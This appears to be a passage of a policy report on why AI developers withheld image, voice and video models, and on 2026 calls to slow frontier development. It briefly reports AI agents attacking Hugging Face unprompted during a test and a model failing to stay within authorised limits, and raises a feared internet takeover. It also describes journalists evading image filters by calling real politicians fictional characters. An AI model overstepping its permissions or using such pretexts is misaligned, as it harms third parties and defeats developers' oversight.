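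| Release condition | "Further safeguards", undefined | A consent check and a list of protected voices, but no promise to release | A "bar" that OpenAI did not publish | OpenAI's own confidence about the effect on elections |
| Change during the delay | Filters, watermarks and customer approval; no public evidence that Google fixed the training data | A recorded consent statement, but no list of protected voices that OpenAI has described | Speaker check, music filter, more red teaming | Filters, limits on uploading faces, signed metadata; also a faster model |
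| Restriction after launch | Partly: filters and watermarks remain, but users can now edit photographs of real people | Yes: OpenAI still decides who may copy a voice | Yes: ChatGPT still offers only preset voices | For a time: by March 2026 OpenAI accepted an uploader's word that the person had consented |

Some answers are better evidence than others. A company seeking publicity would name a frightening harm as readily as a worried company would, so the first question reveals little. The fourth is more useful, because a company that only wanted attention would have little reason to keep an unpopular restriction afterwards. The weight of an answer can be written as:

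odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the answer if the stated harm was the main reason ÷ chance of the answer if it was not)

In this example with invented numbers, a company is initially as likely to be sincere as insincere. If 95% of sincere companies and 85% of insincere ones would name a specific harm, naming one raises the probability of sincerity only from 50% to about 53%. If 80% of sincere companies and 20% of insincere ones would keep a restriction after launch, keeping one raises it from 50% to 80%.

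Lasting restrictions can have other causes, though. Preset voices also protect OpenAI from lawsuits by people whose voices its users might copy.

### The charge that it was publicity

Critics have called these announcements marketing since GPT-2. A company that describes its model as too dangerous to release is also telling investors, recruits and customers that the model is powerful, and outsiders can't check that claim. Some critics say companies cite safety to hide that a model costs too much to run, has a copyright problem or isn't finished.

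Sora best fits the charge that developers cite safety when they have other reasons to delay a release. It was expensive and unfinished when OpenAI first showed it, and approved clips by artists kept it in the public eye during the wait. OpenAI's safety explanation would have been easier to believe if the company had published a release date and a condition for release.

Cost doesn't explain all of Sora's restrictions, however. Refusing to let most subscribers upload photographs of people saved little or no computing power, and it made the product less attractive. OpenAI could have controlled costs just by limiting the number of videos, which it already did.

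Voice Engine is the strongest case against the charge that companies withhold models for publicity. OpenAI kept the cloning feature out of ChatGPT and its text-to-speech service for months before it announced the model, and a secret restriction earns no publicity. By March 2024 it had set prices and a launch date for a limited release, so the product was apparently close to ready. It then left the market to ElevenLabs, which investors valued at more than $3 billion by early 2025. The announcement, with its story of a patient recovering her voice, was good publicity, but OpenAI could have had the same publicity and also sold the product.

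Advanced Voice Mode was partly unfinished when OpenAI demonstrated it, but some of the remaining work was on safety, so the unfinished product and the safety concerns overlap as explanations for the delay.

Copyright concerns better explain Google's later silence about its training data than its original decision to withhold Imagen. Google made that decision in May 2022, and Getty Images and a group of artists did not sue Stability AI over its image generator until early 2023. Google's lawyers may have worried about copyright earlier, but the Imagen researchers had already given other reasons for distrusting the data.

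Without the feared harms, OpenAI would almost certainly have released Voice Engine's cloning feature sooner, since it had planned the launch. Advanced Voice Mode might have come out a few weeks earlier. Sora would probably have waited for the cheaper model anyway, though perhaps only until autumn rather than December. Imagen is the hardest to judge, because Google was cautious about its reputation as well as about misuse, and it had no comparable image product to launch.

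### OpenAI's rules on persuasion and rivals

A company can also loosen its restrictions by changing the general rules behind them. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model's abilities require stronger safeguards. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, dropped persuasion and tracks three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

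OpenAI now handles persuasion outside the framework, through its ordinary rules, which restrict the use of its products for political campaigning, and through its investigations of influence operations. The framework now covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fraud committed with a cloned voice falls far below that scale.

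One argument for the change is that persuasion is useful as well as dangerous. In research at Cornell and MIT, conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories (Fortune, 2025). But Oren Etzioni, who founded TrueMedia, a group that detected political deepfakes, called the downgrade a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. His point has become stronger as later models have outperformed skilled human persuaders in some experiments.

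The old persuasion category probably made no difference to the media models in this report. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice low risk for persuasion, and with Voice Engine and Sora it worried mainly about impersonation. The change matters more for future models, which OpenAI no longer has to test for persuasion under the framework before release.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also added a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

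The clause makes the substitution argument company policy. If every developer adopted it, each could lower its safeguards to slightly above the weakest rival's, and a single careless release could lower standards across the industry step by step. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, saw the update as part of a race to the bottom. The public announcement is a useful check, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the other conditions.

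On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The reason was an upcoming model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, not persuasion or deepfakes. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version as the standard for that model.

### Looser rules for pictures of public figures

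On 25 March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator based on GPT-4o. The previous generator had refused requests to depict politicians and other public figures by name, but the new one generally allowed them. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, defended the change in a blog post that week.

Jang wrote that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a narrower effort to prevent real-world harm. She compared a model that refuses everything to a ship that stays in harbour, where it is safe but does not serve its purpose. She did not think employees of an AI company should decide what other people may create, or who counts as important enough to protect. OpenAI therefore set up a list that let anyone the model could depict opt out.

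The opt-out list reverses the approach OpenAI had wanted for Voice Engine a year earlier, a list that would have protected prominent people in advance. A politician has to know the opt-out list exists and ask to join it, and fakes can circulate in the meantime. Jang was right that there is no neutral way to decide who is prominent, but a developer could avoid that choice by requiring consent from everyone, as OpenAI did for likenesses in Sora 2 six months later.

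Journalists at CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, tested the new rules during Canada's election campaign that spring. They reported that they could get ChatGPT to make compromising fake pictures of politicians by presenting the people in the photographs as fictional characters. The rule depended on the purpose of a picture, so a small lie was enough to get around it.

OpenAI's usage policies, as updated in October 2025, forbid using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. This allows satire that nobody would mistake for a photograph, and it leaves users responsible for following the rule. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, around five values that include harm minimisation and honesty. These values are too general to determine whether ChatGPT should draw a particular senator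 in handcuffs. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company admitted that its current models do not fully reflect the update.

### Laws on the tools and on their output

Governments now set some of the conditions that developers used to set for themselves. The European Union regulates the tools directly, while American federal law mainly covers the people who publish the images and the platforms that carry them.

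| Law | What it forbids or requires | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on "nudification" systems | Forbids offering or using AI systems to make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Companies that supply AI systems in the EU; organisations and professionals that use them | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
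| EU marking and labelling duties | Require machine-readable marks on synthetic media, and disclosure of deepfakes | Suppliers must add the marks; professional users must disclose | Apply since 2 August 2026, with an extension to 2 December for marks on older systems |
| US Take It Down Act | Forbids publishing, or threatening to publish, intimate images without consent, including AI fakes; requires removal within 48 hours of a valid request | Anyone who publishes; online platforms | In force; removal duty since May 2026 |
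| US DEFIANCE Act | Would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue | People who make or share them | Senate passed it in January 2026; House had scheduled no vote by late November |
| US NO FAKES Act | Would forbid unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness | People who distribute copies, and suppliers of tools designed mainly to make them | Not passed by the end of 2025; any bill still pending lapses on 3 January 2027 |

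The EU ban is the closest thing in law to a published release condition. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) make clear that companies may still develop the technical ability to generate such images. They may not put a system on the market in either of two situations, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces from the official text:

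- The system's purpose is to make the forbidden material.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical changes, and the supplier has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse.

Adequate measures have to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The recitals list examples such as cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse, but they set no threshold for adequacy. It's unclear whether the block rates OpenAI reported for Sora 2 would be enough. The European Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

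The EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes is narrower than its publicity suggests. It grew out of public anger over Grok's pictures, which included fakes of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, as reported in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Yet the recitals exclude realistic, partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity. An ordinary bikini picture would therefore fall outside the ban, even if its subject found it humiliating. Legislators drew the line there because clothes shops use AI to show customers how swimwear might look on them.

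The ban also does little to punish a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home, because the AI Act's rules on using a system do not cover purely personal, non-professional activity. That user falls under other laws, including a 2024 EU directive that requires member states to make sharing such images a crime by June 2027. The ban can still help the classmate by making the tool harder to find.

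Open-weight models are a harder case. Under the regulation, what corrections are reasonable depends partly on how a company distributed its system, and the maker of a general image model is probably not responsible if somebody retrains it to make pornography. Whoever offers the retrained version in the EU would be responsible, but may be anonymous and live elsewhere.

Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The EU's AI Office handles systems built into the largest platforms, and national authorities handle many of the others. On the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps in their stores, search results and services.

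Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day, according to findings by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, reported by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators the AI Act requires. A first-day count is weak evidence of how the ban will work in a year. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, told Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that the ban would make such images harder to create and might force large companies to think more about prevention. His expectation about large companies is sensible because they have the most to lose from a fine.

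EU rules require suppliers of any system that generates synthetic audio, images, video or text to add marks that software can detect, and require professional users to tell people when they are looking at a deepfake, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Missing marks can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). By the end of July about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply, the European Commission (2026) reported. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among them.

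Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, thinks the duty responds to a threat that never really materialised. In a post collected under Techdirt's *Deepfakes*, he argues that people will use the marks to accuse honest writers of cheating, because a mark shows that someone used AI but not how much. He has a point about text, but his claim does not hold for sexual images, which harm people whether or not they carry a mark. When the ban began, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that transparency and removing content after the harm were not nearly enough. Her full statement is in Romanian in *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*.

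The Take It Down Act takes the approach Virkkunen considered insufficient. A victim has to find the image and ask the platform to remove it, and the platform then has 48 hours to comply. The Act does not forbid selling a tool that makes such images or require its developer to add safeguards. It does apply to private individuals who publish the images from home, whom the EU ban largely leaves to other laws.

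The DEFIANCE Act would add a right to sue. The Senate passed it unanimously on 13 January 2026, but the House version has been in committee since May 2025, according to *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026) from YAC News, an activist outlet that supports the bill. If the House does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in both chambers.

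Paris Hilton, who has campaigned for the bill, told House leaders in November that her team had found sexual deepfakes of 83 of the 156 women it counted in Congress. The American Sunlight Project counted 25 such women in December 2024. The two groups may have searched differently, so the number may not have tripled. A right to sue would help victims who can identify who made the image and afford a lawyer, but not those whose abuser is anonymous.

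### The Munich accord on election deepfakes

Before any of these laws, 20 technology companies signed a voluntary accord on deceptive AI content in the 2024 elections. They signed it at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February that year, the day after OpenAI showed Sora. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, ElevenLabs, Stability AI, TikTok and X. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, did not sign.

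The signatories promised to assess their models for the risk of deceptive election content, work on watermarks and other provenance tools, try to detect such content on their platforms, and tell the public what they were doing. They did not promise to ban or remove the content or to withhold any model, and the accord set no penalties. Lisa Gilbert of Public Citizen said at the time that companies should hold back realistic video generators until they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI held Sora back until after the US election, though the accord did not require it to.

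Several signatories did act. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates and President Biden in the month before the election. Meta reported that its image generator refused 590,000 such requests. Many of those requests must have been jokes, so the totals don't measure attempted deception.

X had a much weaker record. In August 2024 the Grok chatbot on its platform began producing realistic pictures of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris with few restrictions. xAI, which built Grok, had not signed the accord. It was then a separate company from X, but Elon Musk controlled both.

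The Brennan Center reviewed the signatories' progress in early 2025 and criticised the lack of any real way to hold them to their promises. Companies chose what to report, and outsiders could not compare one company with another. The EU's marking code is also voluntary, but the law behind it applies to companies whether or not they sign.

The accord covered only the 2024 elections. OpenAI replaced its blanket refusal to draw public figures with the opt-out list less than five months after the US election and about a month before Canada's.

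## Holding back a model to slow a capability race

The Munich accord was about misuse, but a developer might also hold back a model for fear that releasing it will push competitors to build more capable AI faster than anyone can make it safe.

### How one company's release speeds up another

A release can help rivals by showing them what is possible, revealing how to do it, and threatening their business. These effects often occur together, but a precaution against one may not prevent the others.

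A few clips on a website are enough to show that something is possible. Research managers spend a lot of money on ideas that fail. Once a competitor shows a result, they know that at least one route works and can move people and computing power to the problem at lower risk. The developer can prevent this only by not disclosing the result.

Publishing a model's method saves rivals the work of discovering it. Google published a detailed paper on Imagen, so withholding the model kept it from misusers but would have done almost nothing to slow a competitor. Developers have since become more secretive. When OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or training method, citing competition as well as safety. Rivals can still train their own models on a product's answers, a practice known as distillation. Dario Amodei, chief executive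 of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

A competitor's release can put commercial pressure even on a company that already has the same technology. Google had declined to release the chatbot that Shazeer and De Freitas built. It announced a public chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, when OpenAI's ChatGPT was hugely popular and Microsoft was about to add OpenAI's technology to its search engine. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance. Google already knew how to build a chatbot, but now risked losing customers by not offering one.

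### Anthropic kept the first Claude for research

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not offer it widely until March 2023. The company explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had chosen to use the model for safety research rather than deploy it publicly. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

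Anthropic generally did not publish its work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities, even without a paper, and it delayed deployment. Of the main cases, this is the closest to a holdback meant purely to slow a race, since Anthropic did not cite fraud, deepfakes or any other misuse when it explained the decision.

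Anthropic could end the holdback because other companies had caught up, above all OpenAI, which released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Releasing Claude would no longer reveal much that rivals had not already seen. Anthropic did not first have to build a particular safeguard, whereas OpenAI said any wide release of voice cloning should require one. If Anthropic had launched Claude in summer 2022, the rush to build chatbots might have started a few months earlier, but this is a guess because nobody knows how the public would have responded.

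In the meantime Anthropic could study the model. The company argued that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers who avoid such models will learn too little. But by this reasoning Anthropic also has to keep building stronger models. It acknowledged that safety research could speed the deployment of dangerous technology, and called the choice a balancing act.

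A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, under *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, reported hearing from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to be near the front, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the front, where it would speed up the race. The commenter doubted that Claude's release fitted this plan. Anthropic's own wording supports the doubt, because the company described the gap as smaller, not closed.

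*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only second-best models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier. Outsiders can't check what people heard in private, but in 2023 Anthropic publicly argued for working on frontier systems. It was also publicly committed to not hastening progress, and it could not fully do both once its models were among the best.

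Amodei now accepts that there is a conflict. His strategy is what he calls a race to the top, in which competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that this works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

### What forecasters told OpenAI about GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In the accompanying safety report, OpenAI described "acceleration risk", the risk that a race could lower safety standards, spread bad habits among developers and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this as one reason for spending eight months on safety research and testing before the launch.

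OpenAI also recruited expert forecasters and asked them how changes to the timing, publicity and sale of GPT-4 would affect signs of such a race. They predicted that delaying the release by a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI launched GPT-4 without the extra delay and demonstrated it in a live stream the same day.

OpenAI published no figures from this exercise, so it is unclear how much the forecasters expected the six months to slow rivals. The company called its method experimental and said it had learned from recent launches that quiet publicity has a limited effect when a model gives ordinary people new abilities. ChatGPT is the obvious example, since OpenAI introduced it modestly as a research preview and the public publicized it anyway.

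OpenAI also examined GPT-4's effects on other countries and thought the most likely one was increased demand for competing products. A quieter launch does little to reduce that demand once people are using the product.

These forecasts are still unusual because OpenAI tried to estimate the race effect before releasing the model. But it launched GPT-4 only once, so it could not compare the outcome with that of a six-month delay.

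### Misuse and race holdbacks compared

| | Misuse holdback | Race holdback |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | People who use the model to deceive, defraud or humiliate others | Competing developers who hurry and test less, and the developer itself if it joins them |
| What the developer must keep back | The working tool, or the harmful feature | The product, the method and sometimes the news that the model exists |
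| What a public demonstration does | Warns likely victims and gives misusers little they can use | Tells rivals that the result is possible |
| What a rival's release does | Gives misusers a substitute, though keeping a harmful feature out of a popular product can still help | Removes most of the reason to wait, since competitors have already seen the result |
| What would end the hold | Safeguards that stop most misuse, or substitutes so good that waiting protects hardly anyone | Rivals catching up, or rules that slow them too |
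| What evidence could show that it worked | Less abuse overall, with no matching rise on other services | Rivals investing or launching later than they had planned, which only they can confirm |

A developer may want both to reduce harm from deepfakes and to slow a capability race, but these aims conflict. The developer should tell the public early that convincing fakes are possible if it is worried about deepfakes, but should tell nobody if it is worried about a race.

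### Whether Sora's demonstration spurred its rivals

OpenAI demonstrated Voice Engine and Sora publicly while withholding them. It said it was presenting Sora early partly to give the public a sense of what AI would soon be able to do. This was a sensible way to prepare people for fake video, but it would have been a very poor way to slow competitors, because rivals learned what was possible while OpenAI gave up the customers a release would have brought. OpenAI also described Sora's general method in a technical overview, though it left out the details of the model and its training.

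The order of events in 2024 looks bad for the demonstration.

| Date | Event | Time after Sora's demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| January | Google published Lumiere | Before it |
| 15 February | OpenAI showed Sora | |
| March | Two groups, Open-Sora and Open-Sora Plan, began publishing code meant to reproduce Sora | About a month or less |
| 27 April | The Chinese company Shengshu Technology and Tsinghua University showed Vidu | 72 days |
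| 14 May | Google announced Veo | 89 days |
| 6 June | Kuaishou released Kling | 112 days |
| 12 June | Luma released Dream Machine | 118 days |
| 17 June | Runway announced Gen-3 Alpha | 123 days |

Five companies showed or released strong video generators within about four months, but this does not prove that Sora prompted them. Building a large video model usually requires collecting millions of clips, securing chips and training for weeks or months, so a company that launched in June had probably started much of that work before February. Runway and Google also built on their own earlier video models.

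The basic method was also public before Sora. William Peebles, who later helped lead the Sora project, published a similar design with Saining Xie in December 2022. The Tsinghua researchers had published the design behind Vidu in September 2022. Several teams with the same papers, similar chips and eager investors could easily have finished at about the same time without copying one another.

There is some direct evidence that Sora's demonstration influenced other projects. The two open projects took Sora's name and said they wanted to reproduce it. Zhu Jun, the Tsinghua professor who led the work on Vidu, said that Sora's approach closely matched his own team's and had made them more determined to continue. The demonstration therefore probably strengthened some existing projects and started a few others. How many months it saved them is unknown. Estimating that would require rivals' budgets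 and schedules from before and after 15 February, or forecasts from January 2024 of when the public would get such tools.

Rivals probably learned very little from Voice Engine, since ElevenLabs was already selling voice cloning and Microsoft had described a system that needed a shorter voice sample.

The race that worries most people in these companies is over models that can write software and do research, and speech and video generators are not central to it either. OpenAI described Sora in 2024 as a step towards simulating the physical world, yet it later dropped the app in favour of work such as coding tools.

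### The 2026 calls to slow down

By 2026 developers had a newer worry, that AI systems were starting to do the work of improving AI. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. In its full form, a model would design and build its successor without human involvement.

Slowing a capability race may require a developer to hold back more than a model's release, because a company can refuse to sell a model and still use it to build the next one. When Elon Musk endorsed slowing down in September 2026, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce the commercial pressure on rivals but leave a company free to keep using its best model for its own research.

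At the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that society may need the option to "buy time", that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not call for a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

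Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. Almost half of the signatures came from Anthropic. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduced, compared the early signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and estimated that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic had signed, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. Staff who didn't sign may have disagreed, not heard about it in time, or disliked signing things. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 267 anonymous signatures among the 1,134 in an unofficial copy of the list made that week.

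In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build itself. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had told them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

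He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check what it does.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) noted that this lets others check on Anthropic but does not slow it down, and that slowing down always depended on someone else.

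Amodei also wrote that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models were too weak for them to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision in 2022 to keep Claude for safety research, on the assumption that studying the models of the day was worth a delay. He may simply think developers can learn far more from the models of 2026, which is probably true.

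In November, Anthropic's CEO announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve how the model behaved, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

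Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable, though safety and security work may go ahead. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

The training delay is not strictly a holdback, because no model was finished and Amodei's reason for it was Anthropic's own readiness. The 14-day wait restricts a finished model, but only inside the company and for one purpose. The broader term "capability restraint" suits the 2026 measures better. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, uses it in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, where he lists it beside progress on safety and better evaluation of risk.

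Outsiders cannot easily verify any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Its author still believes that something moved, because Anthropic reported the delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. The evaluators could in principle confirm such dates, which may be their most useful job.

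### Whether a withheld lead goes to someone worse

The usual argument against holding back a model to slow a race is that careless companies will continue when a careful one stops. Anthropic accepted much of this argument in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company conceded that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange than a coordinated one, but would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going.

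How much one company can achieve alone depends on how far ahead it is:

delay to the frontier = the shorter of (length of the hold, lead over the next developer)

Holding back a model delays the most advanced model available by no more than the company's lead. If a company is a week ahead and waits six weeks, the most advanced model arrives only a week later. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called his six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Those short leads also limit how much a six-week delay can slow the field. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

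The formula assumes that rivals work at the same speed whether or not the leader releases anything. The case for a race holdback is that a release can speed rivals up, by showing them a new method or frightening them into cutting their testing. If a release would have done so, holding the model back delays rivals too, and the total delay is longer than the formula gives. The GPT-4 forecasters expected some effect of this kind, but nobody has published a good estimate of its size.

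Supporters of staying in front add that a leader has influence. Amodei says he asked recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them, and that those companies often then took an interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz grants that this is a nice effect but suspects that some recruits name a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. His main objection is that by racing to build the most capable AI, Anthropic induces others to race too. He also thinks a company in second place can set a good example, and Amodei agrees to some extent. They disagree about how much more influence first place gives and whether that influence is worth the added speed, and neither has evidence that would settle these questions.

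Any company can claim to be the careful one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard name for this situation, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. Here is a version with two companies and invented scores, where higher is better and company A's score comes first:

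| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If lab B slows down, lab A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 points by racing and 1 by slowing down. A does better by racing in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 points each, when they would have had 3 each if both had slowed down. If a law took 2 points from any lab that raced, A would do better by slowing down, because racing would get it 2 points instead of 3 if B slowed down, and 0 instead of 1 if B raced.

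The scores could also be wrong. Suppose A and B both believe that racing is dangerous even for the winner, so that racing against a slower rival is worth 2.5 to them instead of 4. Each would then prefer to slow down if it trusted the other to do the same, and they might need only a reliable way to check on each other, not a penalty. This may be why Amodei began with evaluators. By November he was arguing that only a law could ensure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). This suggests that he does not expect every rival to share his fears.

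Employees who signed the July statement mostly made the same argument. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that developers had to coordinate because nobody was willing to stop alone. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, said competition rewards whoever moves fastest and accepts the most risk. Dean Ball, who runs OpenAI's work on strategic futures, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee signed despite opposing any halt, and promised to fight a permanent pause.

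A few people inside the companies think that acting alone has value. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no laboratory had solved the safety problems well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared standards. His view differs from OpenAI's position in June, which was that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the statement, resigned in September and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives.

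Outside critics objected for opposite reasons. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the signatories had played down the danger to attract more names. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had already dismissed Anthropic's June proposal, telling Scientific American in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer, defended the signatories he knew. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), he said that they were sincere, and that critics might prefer to suspect hidden motives because the alternative is disturbing. He is probably right about his colleagues, but an employee's sincerity does not show what a company will do when slowing down costs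 it money.

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, which could prevent even willing companies from agreeing to develop AI more slowly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) proposes ways for American policy to allow cooperation on safety while keeping the core principles of competition law. Felstead (2026) warned that the law might block the pause Anthropic had suggested. Amodei wants the government to grant an exemption, which a company that slows down by itself would not need.

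In September, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### Other models held back in 2026

Several well-known delays in 2026 had little to do with deepfakes or speeding up rivals. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because it was very good at finding security flaws, which helps attackers as well as defenders. EM360Tech reported that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws with it. If a partner repaired a flaw, criminals could not use it when similar models became common, which Anthropic expected within 6 to 12 months. Limited access to voice cloning offers no similar protection, because a hospital that uses Voice Engine to help its patients does not make anyone else harder to impersonate.

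Amodei later said that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably erased much of Anthropic's several-month lead in the race. Losing that lead was a side effect of the restriction.

Governments imposed other delays, which were not holdbacks because the developers did not choose to wait. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its abilities.

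OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. To fix a fault like that, OpenAI would have to change how the model behaves. Vetting customers or hiding the model from competitors would not remove the fault, which can cause harm even when an honest customer gives the model an ordinary task.
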